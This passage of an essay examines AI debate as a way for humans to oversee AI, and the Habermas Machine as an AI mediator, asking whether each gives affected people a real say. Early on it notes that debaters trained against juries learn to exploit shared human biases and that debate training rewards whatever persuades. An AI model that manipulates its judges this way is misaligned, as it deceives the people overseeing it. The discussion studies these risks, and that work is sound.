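Debaters trained against a jury of seven will also learn to exploit the biases that most people share, because they need to fool only four jurors. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed claims and did not train them against the judges, and they say that their results describe the average case, not the worst case.

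Other defences don't change the number of judges. Kenton and colleagues found that with an extra turn for rebuttal, a weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as a stronger judge without it, although the weakened judge's reliability kept declining at about the same rate during training. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes giving one debater a limited veto. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, the debater who attacks a claim may overwrite up to 1% of their answers. A claim then survives only if the case for it doesn't depend on a few answers that might be mistaken.

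The weakness is that the 1% depends on which questions people are asked. They may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face, but debaters can steer them towards strange questions on which they are nearly always wrong. When a reader asked how anybody could measure the error rate without an answer key, the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers. Such a team could correct an answer about lamp wattage, but not the nurse's refusal to accept having to walk home in the dark.

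### Fewer errors, or a say for those affected

Several judges together may make fewer mistakes than one. A separate reason to add judges is that the decision affects them and they are entitled to a say. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list the underlying problems, biased judgment and "plural and contested values", as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI.

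Research on panels is mostly meant to reduce errors. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes pooling several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, and letting people discuss before they decide. It assumes that each AI output has a quality that somebody could in principle know. The agenda also suggests that representative democracy is a special case of weaker agents supervising stronger ones. This describes part of what voters do, since they can dismiss a government that performs badly. But for Habermas, voters also help make laws legitimate by taking part, which a panel of raters doesn't do, however accurate it is.

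Accuracy and participation can require opposite rules. A panel that aims for accuracy may do best to listen mainly to confident judges. If the town did that, an anxious resident's objection would count for less because she was anxious. Such a panel can also stop adding members once they no longer improve its accuracy, but a night worker has a claim to be heard whether or not she improves the average.

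They conflict most clearly over bias. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) explains that in American jury selection, officials draw a random group of eligible people, and the judge then dismisses those who can't be unbiased. A juror with a stake in the case has to leave. On that principle, the town would exclude the nurse and the man with the lamp outside his window, whereas (D) includes both because the rule affects them.

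After these dismissals, nearly every American jurisdiction lets each side strike more people from the pool. If the pool has 70 blue and 30 red people, a side can leave the red people under-represented by striking them. Letting the sides choose jurors instead can over-represent the minority.

Drawing lots avoids both kinds of manipulation but doesn't guarantee anybody a place. If 5% of the town's adults work nights, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. The organisers could reserve seats for the groups the switch-off affects, but they would first have to identify those groups and may overlook one. A single night worker on the panel can explain what the rule would do to her, but she can't outvote the other 11. A panel that wants to meet (D) therefore has to treat her refusal as a reason to keep looking for a better rule.

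### How to test for participation

The experiments by Rahman et al. and by Carro and colleagues use factual questions, so they can't show whether a panel gives affected people a real say. Carro and colleagues deliberately left out questions of value. A debate might change people's opinions on such a question, but that wouldn't show that they judge better or that their verdicts would train a more honest model. Carro and colleagues write that value questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan a separate paper on them.

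Those measures would still assess the judges from the outside. A test of participation has to ask the people who would live with the result. Researchers could work with towns that are considering a midnight switch-off and give every group the same facts about cost, accidents and sleep. They could then compare four ways of choosing a rule:

1. One resident with no particular stake reads an AI debate and decides.
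2. A random panel reads the debate and votes.
3. Night workers, people with lamps outside their windows and others with a stake read the debate, then discuss the rule and may propose a new one.
4. AI models interview the same kinds of people, argue on their behalf before one judge, and let them correct the arguments before the verdict.

The researchers should measure whether affected residents who took no part can accept the rule and the reasons for it. They should ask in private, since people may say yes in a meeting to avoid a quarrel, and ask again after a few months of dark streets. To tell agreement from a bargain, they should also ask residents whether they would still accept the reasons in somebody else's position.

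An average would hide the most important result, which is whether any group rejects the rule. If night workers are 5% of the town and all reject the switch-off while everyone else accepts it, acceptance is 95% but the rule still fails (D). The researchers would therefore need to report acceptance separately for each group and recruit extra people from the small ones. They would also need many towns or many separate panels, because people who discuss a rule together influence each other and so aren't independent cases.

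The fourth arrangement would test the AI advocates directly. Before the debate, the researchers could ask night workers what matters to them about the lights, and afterwards count how many of those concerns the models raised, dropped or distorted. If the models bring up crime in every debate but never mention the broken kerb, they have not represented the nurse, even if the judge finds them persuasive.

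High acceptance would be good evidence for a rule, but it wouldn't prove the rule right. People can accept a bad rule because they are tired of arguing or have never imagined a better one. A refusal can also be mistaken. For example, the nurse might refuse because she wrongly believes that the lamps by the hospital will go off. Somebody can then correct her, and she can answer again.

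## The Habermas Machine: an AI built to find agreement

The nurse who walks home at two in the morning had no say when a single resident judged an AI debate about the streetlights. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, would collect her opinion and reasons along with those of other residents, then draft a statement they might all endorse.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named the system after Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under idealised conditions (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Habermas had not approved the use of his name, according to *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (European Cultural Foundation, 2025), which draws on an investigation in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

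### From private opinions to a group statement

The system works as a caucus mediator, meaning one who meets each party in private before proposing something they might all accept. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Up to five people privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with their reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
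3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats this process to get several statements.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements, and the participants vote again.
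8. They say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original one.

The participants know that an algorithm writes the statements.

The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants, and it scores each draft for each person. If two drafts' scores for the nurse differ by d, the predicted chance that she prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), or 73% when d = 1. These predictions determine which few drafts the group sees, but its members vote on those drafts themselves.

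Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It takes no account of how strongly people feel. Suppose five residents rate two statements about the streetlights from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Three residents | Two residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: All lights go off at midnight | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
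| B: Lights go off at midnight except on the road from the hospital | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Three of the five prefer A, so A wins, even though all five would accept B. Habermas's principle (D) clearly favours B. The two who lost can criticise A, and a revised draft may then look more like B, but the election rule doesn't guarantee that.

Rankings still have an advantage over ratings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later defence of the system, points out that adding up ratings assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. It adds that organisers could choose a different rule to give minorities more weight.

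### What the experiments found

The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus for every statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

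A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs' statements. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage is therefore modest, and mostly in how well it writes.

The criticism stage made a clearer difference. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers tested this with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote criticisms, then ranked statements from a version of the system that had received the criticisms or from one that had not. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that took the criticisms into account. This is the best evidence that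 what participants write affects the result in a way they value.

To measure agreement, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other. A group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the system, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

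Unanimity is the more relevant figure for Habermas. A group that moves from 3–2 to 4–1 gains 40 points, but one person still disagrees. Even after mediation, about six groups in ten were not unanimous, and people on the same side may have different reasons.

The researchers also had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without mediation. Agreement in these groups did not change, so reading other people's opinions can't explain the effect. But these participants couldn't question or answer each other, so the experiment doesn't show that mediation works better than conversation. The AI may not be essential, because in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

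In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew more often (29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority (20% to 26%). To test whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers used another model to place each text on a scale from "yes" to "no". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism moved the statements towards the minority's views.

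That is reassuring, but the method measures which side a text leans towards, not whether it answers anyone's argument. A statement could lean towards the nurse by proposing to keep more lights on "to prevent crime" without mentioning the broken kerb she trips over. The measure is also rough, since it accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how far people said they agreed or disagreed.

Finally, the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, small groups discussed the same nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as before. Separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to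 enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation led people to shared perspectives. The groups had no contact with each other, so something common to all of them must have shifted their opinions, perhaps the strength of certain arguments or the mediator they shared. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the mediator's statements and the changes in opinion (p = 0.15), which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

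### The checklist for mediation and debate

The Habermas Machine does much better than AI debate on some of the six conditions and has a different weakness on others.

| Condition | Habermas Machine | AI debate (2018 protocol) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Affected people can take part if the organisers invite them | One judge decides for everyone |
| Equal rights to speak and question | Everyone may write, criticise and vote, but participants can't question each other | The debaters have equal turns, and the judge only reads |
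| Expression of needs | People state their needs in their own words | The debaters mention needs if this helps them win |
| Sincerity | The system assumes that people mean what they write | Training rewards whatever persuades the judge |
| Freedom from coercion | Privacy reduces social pressure, but a model selects wording that people will probably endorse | Training selects wording that wins |
| Aim of agreement | The mediator looks for agreement on the participants' behalf | The payoffs reward disagreement |

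The most serious gap is that participants have no right to question each other. The man with a lamp outside his bedroom sees only a group statement, which may contain some version of the nurse's objection. He can criticise the statement, but he can't ask her which part of the road is dangerous, and she can't ask him whether a lampshade would solve his problem. If they could talk, they might agree on a shade and a repaired kerb without turning off any lamps.

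Privacy also has advantages, because someone who is afraid of a neighbour or used to giving way can write what she thinks without anybody watching. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 defence that participants surveyed after the experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had influenced the result. They acknowledge that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy between participants. Organisers of a deliberation therefore have to choose between protecting participants through privacy and letting them learn from each other, unless they do each at a different stage.

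Privacy also makes insincerity harder to notice. The man with the lamp might be content for the lights to go off at midnight but write that he wants them off at nine, hoping the compromise will be midnight. In a conversation, a neighbour could point out that the man usually keeps his own lights on until eleven. Tessler and colleagues accept that the system depends on sincere opinions and don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences. Their participants had little to gain by lying, since no law depended on what they wrote.

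Free expression also requires the models to interpret everyone's writing equally well. They may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the election could count some people's votes wrongly before they see any statement. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, argues that official language already excludes people, and that AI could help by simplifying it and turning personal stories into structured arguments. This might have helped the carer who cried at the hearing about the high street. But the argument a model extracts from her story may leave out what she most wanted people to understand, so she should be able to correct it.

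Unlike an AI debater, which tries to win, the mediator has no side to defend. It selects statements by how people are likely to rank them. The article *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) quotes Tessler as saying that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator." But selecting for endorsement risks favouring vague statements, because they can be easy to endorse. For example, everyone in the town could endorse "The council should take all residents' needs into account at night" and still disagree about the lamps. The 2026 defence warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

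### Endorsement and reasoned agreement

The system may correctly predict that the nurse will rank a statement first, but the man with the lamp can't learn from the prediction or her ranking why she endorses the statement or whether her reasons would hold up to his questions.

She may think the statement is fair to everyone, she may have misread the plan and believe the lights near the hospital will stay on, or she may be tired and find this draft the least bad. Her vote would be the same in each case, but only the first resembles agreement in Habermas's sense, and even then she would have to be ready to defend her view against objections.

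The designers never intended the system to check people's reasons. It cannot verify facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed. At a public event, the legal philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people reach agreement through argument or only refines what they already share. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative".

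"Common ground" is also a lower standard. In the 2026 defence, it means claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them. The nurse might accept "The town needs to save money" so that the discussion can move on. This can help a group write an agenda or record which points it agrees and disagrees on. But it can't show that a norm is valid, because (D) and (U) require people to accept the norm itself.

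Participants' reports suggest the process changed some minds. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. In two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some had presumably found good reasons in the statement, while others may have preferred it because it was better written. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

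### The critics and the defence

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with the nature of the agreement that a consensus-generating AI produces, its moral inclusivity and its effect on people's practical autonomy. As Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as communicative autonomy, roughly people's freedom to form and defend their own positions with others. On this reading, Habermas thought people must be open to agreement to have a discourse, but he never wanted deliberation organised to produce consensus.

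In the streetlights case, the nurse and the man with the lamp have had a discourse if they question each other honestly, even if they still disagree. A system could instead give them a text that both rate 6 out of 7, and they would then have an agreed text without necessarily having had a discourse. The Habermas Machine looks for agreement in place of the participants, whereas Habermas's account relies on their own effort to convince each other.

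Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar point from Habermas's later work, where he calls consensus "unattainable" and treats disagreement as a possible result of good deliberation. Palomo Hernández also examines the values built into the design. Participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for a text that fits them, whereas deliberation should let people work out together what their preferences ought to be.

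Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian because it maximises average agreement, but that describes a 2022 version. The 2024 system uses ranked elections, which can choose a statement with a lower average, as in the example of statements A and B. He also objects that an AI and the designers chose the topics. A model did generate the questions from examples the researchers wrote, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. But as he acknowledges, another organiser could let participants choose the topics.

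Palomo Hernández also argues that the system needs a final agreement and treats it as closed to debate, but the designers describe its statements as proposals that people may criticise, revise or reject. They also say a statement can record a disagreement. His strongest criticism is that participants never argue with each other, and the defence doesn't refute it.

Tessler and colleagues defend the machine by comparing it with the alternatives. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the idea that mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation are hard to combine. Elections give nearly everyone an equal vote but don't require voters to deliberate. Citizens' assemblies combine equality with careful deliberation but include few people. Patients, doctors and the public all contributed to an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys, which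 led to a widely praised system but took 20 years.

The argument from scale is a serious reply, because 6,000 residents can't all question each other. A procedure that includes everyone's opinion could be better than a meeting that 30 people attend. But the experiments used groups of at most five, who could have talked to each other, and the argument doesn't explain why they shouldn't.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where an objection disappeared. But if 5% of residents work nights and residents are assigned to tables at random, about 60 of the 100 tables would have no night worker. Most of the others would have just one, whose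 objection would have to make it into the table's statement and then survive two more rounds of merging.

Other designs support conversation instead of replacing it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. This achieved little by the Habermas Machine's standard of agreement, but Habermas might consider it the better use of AI because the two people had to argue with each other and either could remain unconvinced.

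### Letting AI take part for people

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies the time and effort people spend reading drafts and writing criticisms as the remaining limit on scaling AI mediation, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would bring back the problem of the AI advocates for the night workers, and recent evidence suggests that such representatives agree too easily.

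In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to replay the discussions of 100 groups of people who had worked on the logic puzzle about turning over cards. Each agent started from the answer one person had given before the discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points depending on the model's settings. The gap was almost the same in a comparison that allowed for differences in participation, as about a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents nearly always did. Consensus among the agents also did not indicate that the group was right.

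A town that relied on such agents might therefore find agreement that its residents would never reach. The error could be larger or smaller for a question about streetlights, but the town would have to ask its residents to find out.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compared 54 models with people who had deliberated on 24 cases and found a related weakness. On the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well agreement about reasons matches agreement about what to do, people scored 0.34 on average and the models 0.18. The models had not read the discussions and might do better if they had, but the result is a reason not to use them as substitutes for people without checking.

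### A proposal: test the reasons, then seek agreement

AI debate could provide some of the testing of reasons that the Habermas Machine lacks. In their 2026 defence, Tessler and colleagues suggest that critiques or a debate could help people supervise an AI mediator that summarises a thousand opinions. The design proposed below goes further, but it is untested.

1. Residents write what they want and why, as in the Habermas Machine.
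2. Two AI debaters argue about the factual claims that matter most, such as whether accidents increase after a midnight switch-off. Residents read the arguments and the evidence as well as the verdict.
3. Residents question each other in small groups and may propose new rules.
4. The mediator drafts a statement that also lists unresolved disagreements. One AI debater looks for opinions that the draft distorts or omits, and another defends the draft. The person who wrote the opinion decides who is right.
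5. Each participant accepts or rejects the rule and gives a reason. A rejection sends the group back to step 3. If the deadline passes without agreement, the council decides in the usual way and publishes the objections.

The second step uses debate on questions that have an answer, which is where debate has the most support. In the fourth step, the judge is unusually well qualified. If the draft says that night workers fear crime, the nurse knows better than anybody whether she meant that. She doesn't have to read a thousand opinions, because the debater can show her the sentence in the draft next to her own words.

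Zaghouani proposes tools to help with this. One removes a person's contribution and has the model write the passage again, to see whether the contribution made a difference. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people from under-represented groups would be allowed extra challenges. Humans would have to explicitly approve the final text and could veto it. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for others to test and has no experimental results yet.

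The third step is essential because without it, residents would have better information but still nobody to answer them. It also takes the most time and effort, which gives up much of the speed that makes the Habermas Machine attractive. A town might reasonably save the full procedure for rules that place a heavy burden on some residents.

Several things could go wrong. Whoever selects the factual claims for debate can steer the discussion, so residents should be able to add their own. The debaters could sway residents with rhetoric, just as they can sway a judge. Some claims, such as "The road is dangerous", are only partly factual, so debate can't fully settle them. A resident who can reject every draft may use that power to bargain. The man with the lamp, for example, could refuse every draft until the council paid for new curtains.

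To see whether the extra steps are worth the effort, researchers could randomly assign some groups to all five steps and others to a shorter version with only private opinions, a mediator's draft and a vote. Besides comparing how many people endorse the result, they should ask participants for their main reasons and count how many endorsements depend on a factual mistake, such as the belief that the hospital lights will stay on. They should also use the Deliberative Reason Index to check whether people who agree on the rule agree on the reasons for it. The full procedure might well produce fewer endorsements, because questions bring out objections that a well-written draft can hide. If fewer of the remaining endorsements depended on mistakes, that would be an improvement by Habermas's standard, though it would seem like a failure if endorsements were the only measure.
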